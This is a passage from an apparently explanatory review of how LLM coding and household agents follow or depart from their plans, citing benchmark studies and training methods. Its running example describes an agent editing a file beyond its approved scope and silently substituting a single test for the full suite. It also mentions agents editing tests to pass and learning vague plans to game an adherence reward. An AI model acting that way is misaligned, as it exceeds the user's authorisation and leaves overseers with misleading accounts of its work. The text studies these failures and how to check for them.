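Revising helped all three models on ALFWorld, where an agent often has to start by searching for an object and can only guess its location when writing the plan. On SWE-bench, however, the two smaller models fixed fewer bugs when they could revise. They may have replaced sound plans with worse ones or run out of actions. The two executors also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of revision. Still, the results suggest that being allowed to change a plan only helps an agent that can judge when to change it.

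### Compliance and success

Liu and colleagues tested whether SWE-agent runs that fixed the bug followed the standard plan more closely than runs that didn't. For each model, they reported *p*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if compliance and success were unrelated. Successful runs did follow the plan more closely for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032). DeepSeek-V3's difference was in the same direction but could easily be chance (p = 0.60). GPT-5 mini's difference was in the opposite direction and was also not significant (p = 0.285). A common correction for testing four models would require p to be below 0.0125, which would rule out DeepSeek-R1's result.

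A difference can be small even when its p-value is low. The next table shows average compliance with each altered plan, first in runs that fixed the bug and then in runs that did not.

| Plan | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reproduction | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| No validation | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.46 |
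| Existing tests added | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.65 / 0.34 |
| Summary added | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.68 / 0.44 |
| Reordered | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.49 |
| Reminders | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.42 |

For every model except DeepSeek-R1, the two averages are within 0.05 of each other. DeepSeek-R1's gaps are much larger, but in at least four of these settings, malformed tool calls ended many of its runs early. This lowered both compliance and success, without either causing the other.

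Differences in difficulty can mislead in the same way. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Hard bugs produced both longer runs and more failures, so every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same bug, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps to the failed runs' 39.6. Difficulty could also distort comparisons between compliant and noncompliant runs, and the direction could vary by model. If GPT-5 mini skips reproduction on easy bugs, as Liu and colleagues think, its least compliant runs will include many of its easiest successes.

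Failure can also lower compliance. An agent that keeps patching the wrong file may never reach validation, and its compliance score will then be low because the repair went badly.

Comparing different agents on the same bugs controls for the difficulty of the bugs but not for the ability of the agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that spent more of their runs on validation tended to fix more bugs, with a correlation of 0.50 across the 19 agents. But each agent validated about as much on simple bugs as on complex ones, so the correlation may arise because stronger models habitually validate more and also write better patches. One agent spent 0.1% of its steps on validation and still fixed 78.5% of the bugs.

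### What happened when the plan changed

Experiments that change the plan give better evidence of causation. When Liu and colleagues deleted the standard plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, and larger for the two DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1.

This is good evidence that having the plan in the prompt helps, but not that it helps because models comply with it. The DeepSeek models complied less than Devstral-small yet benefited more from the plan. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan can focus a model's reasoning even when the model doesn't follow it properly. Repeating the plan every five steps also raised success across the models, although Liu and colleagues report that compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3. To isolate the effect of compliance, researchers could give every run the same plan and force a random half of the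 runs to complete each phase.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that an incomplete plan did more harm than no plan. When the plan left out the validation step, GPT-5 mini succeeded much less often, which they attribute to its reliance on tests to catch and correct bad patches. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded only slightly less often, and DeepSeek-R1's losses are hard to interpret because it made malformed tool calls. An agent that follows a plan with a missing safeguard can therefore do worse than one that adds the safeguard itself, so a step that isn't in the plan may be what the task needs.

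The agents fixed some bugs only when they had no plan. Liu and colleagues counted 96 such cases across the four models, or 31 when they included only bugs with the same result in all three runs of the standard plan. The faulty reproduction tests described earlier caused the failures the researchers inspected.

Even so, the 31 cases may overstate how often the plan was to blame. The same kind of count gave 32 cases for the plan without a validation step, but Liu and colleagues found that the agents in those cases had still validated their patches. They suggest that chance still had an effect. If chance can produce those 32 cases, it could also account for many of the 31 here. They also warn that memorised fixes could explain some of these cases. An agent would have no memorised fix for a new bug, so skipping the test could then be a mistake.

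### Can a reader tell a good plan in advance?

Departures would be easier to judge if readers could tell whether a plan was likely to work just by reading it. The judge that Oota and colleagues used could not do this on ALFWorld. They report 20 correlations between its rating of a plan and success at the task, covering two models, five ways of running a plan and two repeats, and 11 are negative. With 134 tasks in each repeat, a correlation has to exceed about 0.17 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only the 0.181 mentioned earlier does, and about one in 20 would be significant by chance if ratings and success were unrelated.

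Qwen3.6-35B had its highest success rate, 79%, with its lowest-rated plans, which averaged 1.94 out of 3. Those were search plans, and the search executor tries several candidates and picks the best result, so the extra attempts probably account for much of the success. The ratings also came from a single mid-sized model, Gemma-4-26B. A better judge might rate plans more accurately, but it still couldn't know where a mug is before the agent has looked for it.

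### A test for a justified departure

If neither compliance nor the look of the plan is a reliable guide, a reader has to judge the departure itself. This work suggests four conditions for a justified one:

1. The agent has learned something relevant since it wrote the plan.
2. It states its reason.
3. It is still pursuing the goal that the user gave it.
4. Its new course of action is within what the user authorised.

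Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent changes its plan in response to new information, while an agent that merely drifts changes it without any. The information should be visible in the trace, as a tool result or a message that arrived after the plan. It can include the agent's discovery that the plan contained a mistake. A failed attempt also provides information. Rao and Georgeff distinguish an action that fails from one that never happens, and point out that a thief who fails to rob a bank is in a different position from one who never tries. Similarly, an agent that has tried to run the suite and seen the server reject the attempt has a reason to change its plan, while an agent that never tried does not.

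When an agent states its reason for departing from a plan, the user can see that there was a decision to review and can check the reason against the trace. The stated reason may not be the real one, since written reasoning can justify a choice that something else caused. It therefore cannot replace the new information.

An open-minded agent may drop a plan because its desires have changed. This is reasonable when the agent acts for itself, but the condition about goals rules it out when the agent acts for a user, because the user decides what the goal is. If an agent told to repair a parser starts trying only to make the tests pass, and edits a test to do so, it has replaced the user's goal.

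The older theories are less useful on authorisation because they mostly concern an agent's own commitments. A user who approves a plan may be permitting certain actions and insisting on certain safeguards, so an agent that skips or adds a step without permission can exceed its authority, even if it announces the change.

Requiring all four conditions for every small change, such as a harmless reordering of steps, would send the user too many messages. The conditions matter for steps that someone is relying on and for actions that are hard to undo.

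### The bug fix again

The agent in the running example gave no reason for any of its three departures, so none passes. The table shows how each could have passed.

| Departure | New information that would support it | What the agent should have done |
|---|---|---|
| Did not write a failing test | The bug report already includes one | Say that it will use the existing test |
| Edited a configuration file | The parser takes a faulty setting from that file | Explain this and ask before editing, because the user approved changes only to the parser |
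| Ran one test instead of the suite | The suite takes forty minutes | Explain this and ask whether one test is enough |

The agent can make the first change without asking permission, because the user still gets the safeguard they agreed to, a test that demonstrates the bug. It needs permission for the other two, since one extends the repair to a new file and the other weakens a check. If the user had already said that the agent could edit any file in the project, the agent would only need to explain the configuration change.

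None of the conditions depends on whether the bug was fixed. Suppose the faulty setting was the real cause and the configuration edit repaired the parser, so the departure helped the task. But a second program reads the same file and starts to fail a week later. A colleague sees that the approved plan mentions only the parser and rules out the repair as a cause. The agent could have prevented this mistake by adding a line about the edit to the plan.

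## Ways to bring actions closer to plans

Developers can try to keep an agent to its plan by having software run the plan, repeating the plan while the agent works, or rewarding the agent in training for following it. Other methods make the agent name the step it is working on or check its reasoning before it acts. Most experiments on these methods measure whether the agent succeeds more often. Few also measure whether its actions came closer to the plan, though the two results can be very different.

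### Letting software run the plan

Oota and colleagues let the model choose one of four types of plan and pass the task to an executor written for that type. The predefined executor follows a fixed list of steps, the sequential one lets the model revise the remaining steps, and the hierarchical one assigns subgoals to workers. The search executor has the model write as many as four alternative plans, runs each from a fresh start, and has a judge pick the best run without seeing the benchmark's evaluation.

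The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed. In each middle column, every task used the same type of plan. In the last column, the model chose a type for each task. The sequential type was never the best, so the table omits it.

| Benchmark | Model | Plan+ReAct | Predefined | Hierarchical | Search | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 72.1 |
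| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 54.0 | 55.0 | 71.4 | 79.6 | 66.7 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-26B | 15.3 | 51.5 | 60.0 | 49.5 | 56.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6-35B | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4-26B | 4.3 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.5 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B | 22.3 | 30.3 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 31.3 |
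| SWE-bench | Gemma-4-26B | 12.6 | 24.7 | 29.0 | 21.1 | 25.7 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 53.7 | 58.0 | 46.0 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6-35B | 33.8 | 36.4 | 39.5 | 57.7 | 40.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma-4-26B | 30.4 | 29.0 | 37.8 | 30.6 | 43.2 |

DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 48% of ALFWorld tasks with Plan+ReAct, 72% when the model chose the type of plan, and 92% when every task used search.

Holding the agent to a list seems to account for only a small part of that gain. The predefined executor comes closest to testing this effect alone. It raised DeepSeek-V4's success by 8 percentage points on ALFWorld and 1 point on SWE-bench, and lowered it by 10 points on WebArena. Gemma gained 36 points on ALFWorld, but it had solved only 11% of those tasks with a plain ReAct loop and no plan, so the executor may have helped mainly by replacing a loop that Gemma used badly.

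Search has the advantage of extra attempts, running an average of 3.3 plans per task with DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld. To measure the effect of repetition, Oota and colleagues ran the plain ReAct loop three times on each task and had the same kind of judge choose a run. Success rose from 44% to 53%. A judge that always picked a successful run when there was one would have reached only 60%, so extra attempts explain little of search's 92%. On SWE-bench, however, three ReAct runs did as well as search (41% against 40%).

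Search also needs an environment that the program can reset. A benchmark can put the household objects back after each attempt, but an agent on a live website may be unable to cancel an order it has placed. The hierarchical executor doesn't need resets and still reached 84% on ALFWorld. Both executors generally used more tokens and model calls than Plan+ReAct.

The models were poor at choosing a type of plan. Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices at random among the tasks, keeping the overall mix the same. With shuffled choices, DeepSeek-V4 would have succeeded on ALFWorld 74.5% of the time, slightly more often than with its real ones. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark tested did reliably better with real choices than with shuffled ones. The test left out Gemma on WebArena, the one case in the table where the model's choices did better than using any single type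 of plan for every task.

A developer would therefore usually do better to try all four types on sample tasks and use the best one. Showing the model eight worked examples of the choice can also help. When DeepSeek-V4 reasoned before choosing, the examples raised its success on ALFWorld from 66% to 81%, still well below the 92% for search.

### Plans in order, but unfinished

These executors are built to start the steps in the planned order, so Oota and colleagues did not run their verifier on the resulting traces. But the model can still depart from the plan within a step. If an executor tells the agent to run the full test suite and the agent runs only one test without reporting the change, the executor's log will still show the right step at the right time.

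The hierarchical executor also left many plans unfinished. On ALFWorld, it completed 79–85% of planned steps, depending on the model, but finished the whole plan in only 30–41% of tasks. The next table gives its results with DeepSeek-V4 on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Steps planned per task | Steps completed per task | Whole plan completed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 13.1 | 10.4 | 37% | 84% |
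| Mind2Web | 4.8 | 2.6 | 1% | 4% |
| SWE-bench | 13.7 | 2.0 | 0.5% | 44% |

The most surprising row is SWE-bench, where the hierarchical executor fixed more bugs than any other type but completed about two of its fourteen planned steps. (The step counts in this row come from a single repeat.) Its success therefore did not come from carrying out the whole plan. Dividing the task among workers may have helped each one concentrate on its part. If a user approved a plan because it included certain tests and the run ended before those tests, a higher success rate would do little to reassure them.

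Enforcement may not increase the share of plans that an agent completes. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 finished 9% of its plans under the predefined executor, whereas it kept to 29% of its predefined plans in the generic loop. The comparison is loose because the verifier credits an attempted step even if the attempt fails, and the model chose predefined plans for only some of the tasks in the generic loop. Running the same verifier on both sets of traces would give a fair comparison.

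### Repeating the plan

A much less demanding method is to have the scaffold show the model the plan again while leaving the model in control. Liu and colleagues did this every five steps with SWE-agent's standard plan. Compared with the scores without reminders, which come from the earlier version of their study, average compliance rose by about 0.02 for DeepSeek-V3 and hardly changed for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.74 without reminders, but with them only 0.71 in successful runs and 0.42 in failed ones, although Liu and colleagues say its compliance stayed about the same. In the failed runs, it covered only 28% of the planned phases and did no unplanned work. Malformed tool calls produced the same pattern under other plans, so they may be the cause here too.

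Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that success improved for all four models. They think reminders stop an agent from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories. This could explain why success rose while compliance barely changed, because their compliance score counts reading an unrelated directory as navigation, the same as reading the right file. Reminding the agent of the bug report instead of the plan would show whether the plan itself matters.

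Reminders may not work as well elsewhere. In Mehta and Datta's household tasks, neither reinserting the plan nor keeping it when the scaffold dropped most of the history improved success. A reminder can also repeat an outdated plan. This risk is small with SWE-agent's general workflow but larger with a self-written plan that names a particular file.

One option is to update the plan before reminding the agent of it. Lu and colleagues use a loop called AdaPlan, in which the model writes a plan for the whole task and can rewrite the remaining steps after every result. Without extra training, switching from ReAct to AdaPlan raised three small models' average scores on six benchmarks from 41.0 to 48.7 points, from 41.7 to 47.3, and from 49.4 to 53.0. AdaPlan both reminds the agent of its plan and lets it revise that plan, so these results cannot show which of the two helped.

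On longer tasks, such as those in ALFWorld, AdaPlan used about 450 tokens per task, compared with 560 for ReAct, because the agent took fewer wrong steps. On short tasks, it used more tokens than ReAct, about 300 compared with 180.

### Rewarding adherence in training

Lu and colleagues also train agents to follow plans. In the first stage of their method, PilotRL, DeepSeek-V3 writes the plans and the agent only has to carry them out. DeepSeek-V3 then compares the agent's actions with the current step of the plan and gives 2 points for full compliance, 1 for partial compliance and 0 for none. For example, the agent gets 1 point if it uses only one of several tools that a step needs.

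The reward is the sum of this score, a score for correct formatting and a score for the result, each normalised. If each runs from 0 to 1, an agent that follows its plan perfectly but fails gets as much reward as one that ignores its plan and succeeds efficiently. This is a strong incentive to follow the plan. In the earlier example of eight bug-fixing runs, a bonus of just over a quarter of the reward for success was enough to favour writing the promised test.

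For Llama-3.1-8B, judged adherence rose markedly during the first stage, then grew slightly in the later stages, even though they no longer used this score as a reward. That is encouraging, but when Lu and colleagues removed or rearranged parts of the training in ablations, they measured only task performance. The table averages the scores of three models over six benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
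|---|---|
| All three stages in order | 69.6 |
| No first stage (following plans) | 66.7 |
| No second stage (writing plans) | 66.6 |
| No third stage (overall result) | 67.8 |
| Second stage before the first | 68.5 |
| All rewards at once | 67.3 |

Removing the first stage lowered the average by about 3 points, but it removed DeepSeek-V3's plans as well as the adherence score, and gave the other two stages more training time. No ablation removed only the adherence score, so its contribution is unknown. The driving study described earlier is better evidence that such rewards can work, although its plans had only one step. In that study, a reward for agreement raised the match between decisions and paths from 88.5% to 98.8%.

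The adherence score takes a lot of computation. One pass through PilotRL's 5,725 training tasks, with 16 attempts at each, produces 91,600 runs for DeepSeek-V3 to judge. The same model also simulated the environments and graded the final tests. An agent might therefore learn behavior that DeepSeek-V3 counts as following the plan but that a different judge or a user might not.

### Plans that are too easy to follow

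Rewarding adherence gives an agent an incentive to write vaguer plans, because they are easier to match. In the running example, the coarsest version of the plan hid every departure. PilotRL's first stage avoids this problem because another model writes the plans. The second stage is more exposed to it because the agent writes the plans, and part of their score depends on how well its actions match them. The score also rewards clarity and correctness, and the agent still has to complete the task, which discourages useless plans. But a clear, correct plan can still leave out safeguards the user wants.

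Lu and colleagues' results don't show whether the agent's plans became vaguer, because their main results and ablations measure task success. The steady adherence score after the first stage doesn't show this either, because by then the agent was following its own plans, which may have become easier to follow. AdaPlan also lets the agent revise its plan after every result, which makes a high adherence score easier to get, as with Oota and colleagues' sequential executor.

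An agent rewarded for following its plan might learn to write vague plans, which are easier to follow. The closest evidence comes from two studies that didn't use such a reward, so they don't show this directly. In *RAGEN*, agents wrote much less reasoning as training went on, and in *RAGEN-2* their reasoning became generic when rewards varied little. Researchers could test for the problem by comparing plans from early and late in training with traces from unrelated tasks. If the later plans match more of those traces, they have become vaguer.

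### Naming the step and checking the reasoning

Having the agent name the step that each action serves could help it keep to its plan, as well as measure fidelity as suggested earlier. Every tool call could include an extra field for the step. The scaffold could reject any call that left the field empty and, at the end, list the steps the agent never named. In the running example, the list would contain the failing test.

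But the label, like a tick on a to-do list, is only the agent's claim. The agent could wrongly say that the configuration edit served "edit the parser". Wang's poker agents almost always filled in a marked line correctly, so models can probably manage the format, but that doesn't show whether their labels would be accurate over a long task. An enforcing executor has an advantage here because it can log which step was active when each action ran.

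Another approach makes the agent check its reasoning before it acts. SAVeR, the method in *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), is meant to keep an agent from storing an unsupported belief and relying on it in many later steps. The agent generates several candidate beliefs from the viewpoints of different personas and chooses among them. An adversarial audit then looks for logical errors and claims that go beyond the evidence. The agent repairs these with the smallest changes that meet a set of acceptance criteria before acting.

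Yuan and colleagues report that SAVeR consistently made reasoning more faithful on six datasets, while task performance remained "competitive", a weaker claim than improvement. They call reasoning faithful if it respects logic and evidence, so an agent could pass SAVeR's audit and still skip a planned step. SAVeR might prevent a departure from the plan that starts with a mistake, such as a false belief that the bug report already includes a failing test. It also targets the fault Wang found in the poker agents, whose decisions often did not follow from their reasons. The drawback is that the agent must generate extra text for the candidates, the audit and the repairs.

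### Separating the planner from the executor

Some developers give planning and execution to separate agents so that error messages and raw tool output don't crowd the planner's context. *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026), presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, compared three designs using GPT-4o on MCPBench, a tool-use benchmark. The designs were a single agent, a separate planner and executor with a shared memory, and the same arrangement with the memory on its own server. Each design attempted 15 tasks at each of six levels of distraction.

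All three designs completed every task. With few distractors, the single agent scored higher than the fully separated design on all five quality measures. The gap was widest for choosing the right tool inputs (8.08 against 7.12 out of 10) and narrow for planning (4.77 against 4.63). With only 15 tasks, the difference in planning could easily be due to chance.

| Design | Time with 6 distractors | Time with 25 distractors |
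|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71 s | 231 s |
| Separate planner and executor, shared memory | 108 s | 244 s |
| Separate planner, executor and memory | 189 s | 260 s |

In Sompalle's comparison, the single agent was the fastest design with 25 distractors, the most tested. Sompalle concludes that separating the planner from the executor works better when there are many distractors, because the separated design slowed down least as distractors were added. It would save time only if that trend continued beyond 25. The comparison also did not measure whether the executor did what the planner had written.

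Lu and colleagues also found that a single model trained both to plan and to act did better than separately trained planners and executors, averaging 69.6 compared with 65.7. However, the separate models did not go through the final stage of joint training, which may explain part of the difference.

### Which departures each method can catch

The table shows what each method could do about the three departures in the running example, based on how the method works. It leaves out separating the planner from the executor because that does not check actions against the plan unless the executor also enforces the plan.

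| Method | No failing test | Configuration edit | One test instead of the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing executor | Starts the step, if the run lasts long enough | Does not check | Does not check |
| Reminder | May prompt the agent to write the test | May keep the agent on the parser | May prompt the agent to run the suite |
| Adherence reward | Discourages it in training | Discourages it in training | Discourages it less, if the judge gives partial credit |
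| Step labels | Reveal that no action served the step | Reveal it, if the agent labels it honestly | Reveal it only if someone checks the label |
| Audit of reasoning | Helps if a faulty belief caused it | Helps if a faulty belief caused it | Helps if a faulty belief caused it |

Substitution is the hardest deviation to catch because what the agent does resembles the planned step, but ordinary code can help prevent it. If the scaffold runs the full test suite itself when the plan reaches that step, the model cannot run a single test instead. The scaffold can also block edits to files outside the approved plan until the user agrees. Neither rule depends on a model's judgement, but someone has to specify the command and the permitted files before the work begins. That is easy for "run the full test suite" and much harder for "write a failing test", because a program can confirm that a new test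 fails but not that the bug causes the failure.
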